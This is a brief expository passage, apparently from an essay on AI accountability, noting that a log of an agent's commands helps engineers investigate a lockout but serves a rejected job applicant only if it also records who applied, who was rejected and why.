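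A shared control may serve only one purpose if nobody plans for the other. For example, a log of every command an agent runs would help engineers investigate a lockout, but it would be of little use to a rejected job applicant unless it also recorded who applied, whom the software rejected, and why.
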